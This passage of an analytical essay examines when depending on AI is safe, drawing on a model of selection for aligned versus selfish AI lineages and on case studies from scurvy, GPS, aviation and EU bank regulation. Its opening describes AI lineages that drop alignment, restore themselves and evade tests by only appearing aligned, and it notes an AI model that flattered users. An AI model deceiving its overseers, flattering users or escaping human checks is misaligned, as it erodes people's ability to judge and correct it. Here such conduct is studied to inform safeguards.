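or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is what the lineage can get without alignment, either because people restore selfish instances by mistake or because it restores itself.

Take a 2% chance of a shock in each cycle and a cost of 10%. The formula then gives:

| Accuracy of people's support (s) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (h) | Aligned share |
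|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

The table contains two thresholds. If people direct their support with less than about 85.5% accuracy, selection favours no alignment, even in AI that cannot restore itself at all. This is a demanding requirement, since a coin toss would be 50% accurate. Selection also favours no alignment, however accurate people are, if the AI's own capacity reaches about 20% of people's. This limit is strict because AI can stop benefiting people long before it can do without them.

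In the first row, selection favours some alignment because rare failures can outweigh a steady saving, as they can in microbes. A completely selfish lineage grows fastest until the first shock, when nobody restores it and it dies out. A lineage that is 20% aligned grows only 2% more slowly in normal times, and some of it survives the shock.

Regular rewards can work better than rescue. If people also reward instances in normal times, selection favours full alignment once the extra reward for aligned instances makes up for what they lose by being aligned. If alignment reduces what an instance produces by 10%, and people can tell aligned from unaligned instances with 90% accuracy, the reward would have to be worth 12.5% of what an instance normally produces.

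### Why the protection can fade

AI lineages can invest in restoring themselves. Once a unit of resources spent on backup systems protects a lineage better than a unit spent on helping people, selection abruptly stops favoring alignment, and the lineage relies on backups instead of people for protection.

Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose an AI's capacity to restore itself is 3% of what people can offer each instance. If the number of instances rises tenfold and people's total capacity stays the same, people can offer each instance a tenth as much help. The ratio rises to 30%, which is past the threshold.

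People may also stop checking which AI deserves their support, for the same reason the ten hospitals gave up their reserve. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefit of checking is completely shared, checkers disappear from the population. If checkers get some extra benefit themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already check to influence the AI.

Partial alignment of AI may not be enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, the human population needed at least 32% of AI behaviour to be aligned to survive in the long run. In 1,000 runs from the same starting conditions, people secured their future within ten human generations only 52% of the time. Whether they did depended on the chance timing of shocks, because early shocks held back the AI while the human population grew. AI that could not restore itself at all never drove people to extinction in the model,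 because human decline also left the AI unable to recover.

Human control helps only up to a point. People can penalise selfish AI by restricting its use, but if their tests are sometimes wrong, a very heavy penalty may favour AI that merely looks aligned. The benefit can also disappear when the control ends. In one example, people stop favouring aligned AI, which then has a 5% disadvantage in each AI generation. Over one human generation, in which 50 AI generations pass, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish AI falls to about 8% of its earlier value.

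Lo and Zhao make several strong assumptions in their model. They assume that an AI lineage inherits its behaviour, that only two actions are possible, and that instances choose independently while shocks hit them all together. In the model, AI does not plan ahead or try to influence the people judging it. Lo and Zhao also assume that selfish AI activity harms people and that people's willingness to check is inherited, although in reality people could pass laws or pay inspectors. They accept that the quantities are hard to estimate and present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

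The model also leaves out the companies that now decide which AI systems survive. A company restores and copies the systems that serve its own interests, which may not be the ones that serve the public. Customers can influence the choice, as they did when they got GPT-4o back. In the model's terms, that was a rescue after a shock, but users asked for the system they missed. An earlier version of GPT-4o had flattered users, and people who reward flattery are not directing their support accurately.

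## What makes dependence on AI safe?

Dependence on AI is fairly safe if users can replace a failed AI service before its loss does them serious harm, and if someone independent of the supplier can tell good work from bad. Competing suppliers, contracts and a reserve of skilled people also help, but much less once nobody can judge the AI's work. Airlines and banks already have safeguards of this kind. The evidence of the dangers is better than the evidence of how well the safeguards work.

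### Six conditions

Dependence can go wrong if the supply stops, if the supplier demands more for it, or if its quality drops and nobody notices. Six conditions protect against these failures.

If one supplier fails, a user can switch to another, unless both fail at once. Suppose each of two AI services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If a quarter of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a data centre they both rent, both are down at once for about 22 hours. Adding a third service in the same data centre would hardly help. Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call* describes a real case from July 2024, when one faulty update to the security software CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals at the same time.

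Users also have to replace the supply before its absence does serious harm. The harm begins when the supply fails, even if nobody has noticed yet, so the condition is

time to notice + replacement time < time one can go without

A reserve of people who keep the skill can shorten the replacement time. It may also be the only protection if every AI supplier fails at once.

A supplier can demand more only if it can withhold the supply, and it is less likely to withhold it if it also depends on the user. That dependence has to be substantial, since a company with a million customers loses little when one leaves.

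Finally, somebody has to be able to judge the quality of what the AI supplies, or it can get worse without anyone noticing. Judging the work doesn't always require the skill to do it. For example, it is hard to find two large prime numbers that multiply to give a particular number, but anyone who can multiply can check the answer.

A user may not need all six conditions. For example, someone who can replace a supplier within an hour needs little power over it. The table shows how the conditions apply to several cases.

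| Case | Suppliers fail separately | Little power to withhold | Replaced in time | Someone can judge | Supplier needs user | Reserve of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C, varied diet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impossible |
| Vitamin C, early long voyages | No | No | No | No | Yes | Impossible |
| Calculators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite navigation, car | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
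| Satellite navigation, ship | Partly | Partly | If the crew has trained | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI programming help | Partly | No | Usually | Partly | Yes | For now |
| AI checking AI, no experts left | Unknown | No | No | No | Partly | No |

### Vitamin C on land and at sea

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot because a gene for the last step in making it stopped working in our distant primate ancestors. The loss may have been an advantage, or it may have done no harm because those ancestors ate plenty of fruit and leaves. Nobody can regain the ability through practice, so we depend on food for vitamin C as completely as an auxotroph depends on its neighbours.

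Depending on food for vitamin C is safe for someone with a varied diet. Many unrelated plants contain it, so one failed harvest does not cut off the supply. The body's stores also last one to three months, which is usually long enough to find another source.

Sailors on long voyages had neither protection. They lived mainly on salted meat and dry biscuit, which contain almost no vitamin C, and could be months from the next port. Many died of scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C. The cause was ignorance rather than exploitation, since a navy needs its sailors alive and nobody knew what the food lacked. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on pairs of sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice routinely until 1795.

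Even then, nobody knew why lemon juice worked. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages so short by then that few crews noticed the difference, but scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875. The navy could have bought better juice and had every reason to, but it had no way to measure the juice's vitamin C, which chemists did not identify until around 1930.

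### Calculators and satellite navigation

Calculators meet all six conditions. Many companies make them, they keep working if the maker closes, a new one costs little, and schools still teach arithmetic.

People can check the answers too. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. Most users would never have noticed, and Intel at first downplayed the fault. But anyone could confirm it with a different computer or a pencil, and within about two months of Nicely's announcement Intel offered to replace the chips. His check protected millions of people who could not judge the chip's answers themselves or had never thought to check them.

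Satellite navigation is less secure. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China each run a system, and many phones use several of them. But the signals are all faint and use similar frequencies, so one jammer can block them all at once. Governments also have some power to withhold the service, and until 2000 the United States deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate.

The danger of relying on GPS depends largely on where the user is. A driver who loses the signal can read road signs or stop and ask for directions, and would notice if the map showed the car in a lake. A ship's crew in mid-ocean may not notice a false position for hours, and if they don't already know celestial navigation, it is then too late to learn it.

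### AI that writes programs

Several companies sell AI that writes programs, and a customer can often switch between them within days, as Windsurf partly did when Anthropic cut off most of its access. The companies can withdraw the service, but they need the income. Programmers can also check the AI's work by running the program it writes. But tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so a program that passes may still let in a hacker.

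Replacing the AI takes longer if it has written a lot of code that nobody has read. Suppose a firm has a million lines of such code, and a programmer can read and understand 200 lines an hour. Reading it all takes 5,000 hours, or about three months for ten programmers. That may be too slow if a fault is costing the firm money every day. Another AI could read the code much faster, which solves the problem if the firm has only lost a supplier, but helps less if the firm no longer trusts AI to understand the code.

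Many programmers learned their trade before AI could do it, so they now form a good reserve of people who can program without AI. This reserve will shrink as they retire unless beginners learn to program well enough to replace them.

### AI that checks other AI

Because AI works so quickly, firms have good reason to use one AI to check another. How well the check works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

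Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of its tasks, and a second AI catches 90% of those mistakes. Then 0.5% of tasks contain an uncaught mistake. Now suppose the two AIs were trained on similar data, and the second cannot detect half of the first one's mistakes. If it still catches 90% of the rest, 2.75% of tasks contain an uncaught mistake, more than five times as many.

A manager who cannot judge the work may prefer the pair with the worse checker. The good checker flags 4.5% of tasks and the worse one only 2.25%, so the first AI seems to make fewer mistakes with the worse checker.

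Experts could find the problem by examining a sample of the tasks that the checker had approved. In 1,000 such tasks, they would find about five mistakes with the good checker and about 28 with the half-blind one. But if the experts have lost the ability to see the mistakes that the checker misses, or if they ask the same AI for help, the sample will look fine in both cases.

Without anyone who can judge the work, the other protections weaken as well:

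- Customers can't tell which supplier is best, so suppliers compete on price and on how convincing their work looks.
- A contract may stop a supplier from withdrawing its service, but the supplier can provide a worse one without anyone objecting.
- Fast replacement makes little difference. If a fault goes unnoticed for 200 days and replacing the AI takes three, the harm lasts 203 days.
- A supplier that needs its customers has reason to avoid only the faults they can detect, much as selection in Lo and Zhao's model favoured alignment only if people directed their support accurately.
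- The reserve may be ready to take over, but nobody calls on it.

People can still detect some failures without being experts. If two AI systems disagree, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. People can also judge some work, such as a weather forecast, by its results, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Comparing systems is less reliable when they share a mistake, and results are less useful when they take years to appear, as they may with a medical diagnosis.

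Not every user has to be able to judge an AI's work. Most patients cannot assess a surgeon's technique, and rely on other surgeons to do so. But the people who judge the work must not depend on the supplier for their judgement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets a similar rule for European banks. They must keep enough skill and knowledge in-house to oversee suppliers of important computing services, and may not rely indefinitely on certificates and the supplier's own audit reports alone.

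Checking AI's work becomes harder as AI overtakes the experts, because they can no longer verify a result by doing the task themselves. They may still be able to check separate steps or compare predictions with what happens. Where neither is possible, adding more AI checkers gives people no independent reason to trust the result.

### How large a reserve?

The size of the reserve depends on how quickly it can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a country needs 10,000 practitioners of a skill, and that each can train four others in three months. If the new practitioners can immediately teach in turn, the number multiplies by five every three months. Starting from a reserve of R people, after n rounds of training there are

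R × 5ⁿ

A reserve of 500 trained people grows to 2,500 after three months and 12,500 after six. A reserve of 100 needs nine months to reach 12,500, and with no reserve, training cannot begin.

The assumption that people can teach a skill as soon as they learn it is doubtful. New practitioners may know how to do the routine work but not why it sometimes goes wrong, and each round of teaching can pass on the mistakes of the one before. The table shows how much longer it takes to reach 10,000 practitioners if new ones need three months of practice before they can teach, or if only the original reserve can teach.

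| Reserve | Can teach at once | Can teach after three months' practice | Only the reserve can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 9 months | 15 months | 6 years 3 months |
| None | Never | Never | Never |

A small reserve is therefore much riskier than a large one. If new practitioners can't teach, a reserve of 500 takes two and a half times as long to reach the target, while a reserve of 100 takes more than eight times as long. Both estimates are optimistic because they are based on the whole reserve teaching, and in an emergency many of its members would be busy doing the work.

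The size of the reserve also has to depend on how long people can go without the work. If new practitioners can teach at once, 400 people are enough for the country to recover in six months, but it needs 2,000 if it can wait only three. For work that can't wait at all, such as emergency surgery, the reserve has to be large enough to do all the urgent cases on the first day.

A reserve of 500 people working without AI is 5% of the workforce. The country could get about the same number of unaided hours by having all 10,000 practitioners work without AI 5% of the time. But if Park and colleagues' simulations are roughly right, even 20% unaided work would not prevent most of the loss of skill, and a few people in full practice are a better reserve than many who practise occasionally. A small group can't check everyone else's daily work, though, and it may disappear if its members retire at about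 the same time.

### Practice without the autopilot

Aviation has the longest experience of keeping up human skills for work that machines usually do. In 2013 the FAA, which regulates American aviation, warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. The increase fits the earlier evidence that pilots' thinking skills fade without practice, though it does not prove that automation caused the errors. An FAA safety leaflet lists recognising a failure among these thinking skills. This makes their loss more dangerous, because pilots have to recognise that the automation has failed before they can take over from it.

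In 2017 the FAA urged airlines to encourage manual flying and let crews decide when it was suitable (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller guidance in the form of recommended practices. According to an extract that bLizZuE posted on a pilots' forum (*AC 120-123*), the guidance encourages pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand "at least periodically", and potentially the entire flight.

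It is unclear how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. This leaves room for good judgement, but also makes it easier for a busy airline to give its pilots very little practice.

Pilots who practise flying by hand give up some of the benefits of automation. EASA (2013), the European aviation regulator, credits automation with making routine flying more precise, reducing opportunities for error and giving crews more time to watch for problems. Practising on a clear day at a quiet airport keeps the risk low but prepares pilots poorly for an emergency, so they also train in simulators.

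Hospitals could keep doctors' diagnostic skills in practice without giving any patient worse care. A doctor could record a judgement on a scan before seeing the AI's answer, and then use both. This takes more of the doctor's time, so the hospital would lose part of what it saved by using AI. But the hospital could also tell whether the doctor or the AI was getting worse.

### Exit plans for banks

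The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Under the Council of the European Union's text, a bank that buys a computing service for an important function must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the bank's business. It must identify another supplier or a way to do the work itself, and test the plan. Before signing, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

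The Commission's 2024 regulation requires banks to have a realistic plan for each contract in case of long interruptions, poor service or sudden termination. Banks must also consider whether sanctions or embargoes could cut off a foreign supplier.

These rules address several of the six conditions. The transition period limits the supplier's power to withhold the service, and the exit plan should shorten the replacement time. But a bankrupt supplier may be unable to continue the service, whatever the contract says, and a government could order a supplier to stop.

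A plan to leave a supplier is also no use without an alternative. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that banks outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Banks therefore had no easy alternative for about 78% of their outsourced critical functions.

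That figure describes the end of 2023, before DORA applied, and covers other services as well as computing. It also counts "difficult" and "impossible" cases together. In an earlier analysis, the ECB (2024) classed only 5% of critical outsourcing contracts as impossible to move to another supplier and 20% as impossible to bring in-house. But half of the contracts supported time-critical functions, so for many of them a difficult move might be too slow.

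It is too early to say how much DORA has helped. Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*, says DORA has given supervisors a better view of banks' dependence on suppliers, but some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for interruptions. Cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. Supervisors also had trouble enforcing earlier rules. In 2024 the ECB found that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke the rules, and that banks had not audited 60% of those contracts in the previous three years.

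Outside suppliers often cause technology failures. They caused about a third of those in the first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In France, 60% of serious incidents were linked to outside suppliers, according to *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026). The French figure includes indirect links, which may explain part of the difference.

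Written plans are weak evidence that a bank could leave its supplier. Eurofi's *cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of discussions in the financial industry, argues for frequent drills that include senior managers. But a full drill is risky because switching suppliers is a large change to a bank's IT systems. Tuominen reports that changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025.

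Supervisors can also inspect suppliers they have designated as critical. They have designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials expect specialist AI developers to qualify eventually but have set no timetable. A bank may depend on such a developer without having a contract with it, because the bank uses another firm's software that relies on the developer's model. If two software suppliers use the same model, a failure of that model would affect both.

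Reducing dependence is expensive. *European, Asian banks to boost spending on 'data repatriation'* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that large European and Asian banks plan to increase spending by 51% a year to bring data back under their own control. A cheaper way to gain bargaining power is to buy together. *Dutch watchdogs urge Europe's banks to pool buying power* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators want banks to do this when they negotiate with American cloud and AI suppliers. A bank that provides 0.1% of a supplier's income has little influence, but 100 such banks together provide 10%. If they all chose the same supplier, however, they would get a better price at the risk of failing together.

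### Easier switching and a second model

The EU Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud service, and probably many online AI services. It also covers foreign companies with customers in the EU (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*). Suppliers must remove obstacles to switching and, according to Particle.news' *EU Data Act Takes Effect, Forcing Easier Cloud Switching*, let customers move within a 30-day transition period. The law bans switching charges from 12 January 2027 (text reproduced by Hannes Snellman), so nobody can yet know how much the ban will help.

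Customers will still face other costs. Suppliers can impose penalties for ending a contract early, and the law does not clearly limit these penalties (DLA Piper, 2025). The old supplier must help with the move but need not rebuild the service at the new one (Faegre Drinker, 2025). For AI, much of the expense is likely to come from testing how the new model behaves and retraining staff. If switching costs a firm 10 in charges, 40 in penalties and 150 in testing and training, the ban removes only the charges, which are 5% of the total.

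An open-weight model protects better against withdrawal because a firm can keep its own copy. Suppose a firm gets 10 units of value a day from its usual AI and would get 7 from an open-weight backup. If the usual AI is unavailable for 30 days, the firm loses 90 units with the backup ready and 300 without it. Keeping the backup ready costs 0.1 units a day, or 36.5 a year, so it is worth keeping if such interruptions happen more often than about once in six years.

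Even when nothing fails, the backup limits what the firm's usual supplier can charge to about 3 a day more than the backup would cost to run, because the firm could switch. But the firm needs suitable computers and people who know how to use them. It also has to test the backup regularly, and either repair security faults itself or wait for someone else to do so. If the two models learned from similar data, they may share mistakes, so an open-weight model can be a good replacement during an outage but a poor check on the usual model's answers.

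### When dependence is worth accepting

Some dependence is worth accepting even when it fails several of the conditions. EASA warns about pilots' manual skills, but it also credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement in flight safety. Flying without autopilot would protect those skills, but more people would probably die.

Suppose AI diagnosis saves 100 lives a year in a region. Once every 20 years it fails for long enough that 300 people die who would have lived if doctors had kept their skills. Over 20 years, the region saves 2,000 lives and loses 300, so it is much better off with the AI. If a reserve of doctors who can diagnose without AI would reduce the deaths in each failure from 300 to 100, the reserve is worth paying for too, unless the same money would save more than 200 lives elsewhere over those 20 years.

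This calculation works only if the region recovers after each failure. If a failure could permanently destroy a society's ability to feed itself or control its weapons, a long run of good years could not make up for it. People would also need a realistic estimate of how often the AI fails and how much harm its failures do. They can get one only if someone can still judge the AI's work.
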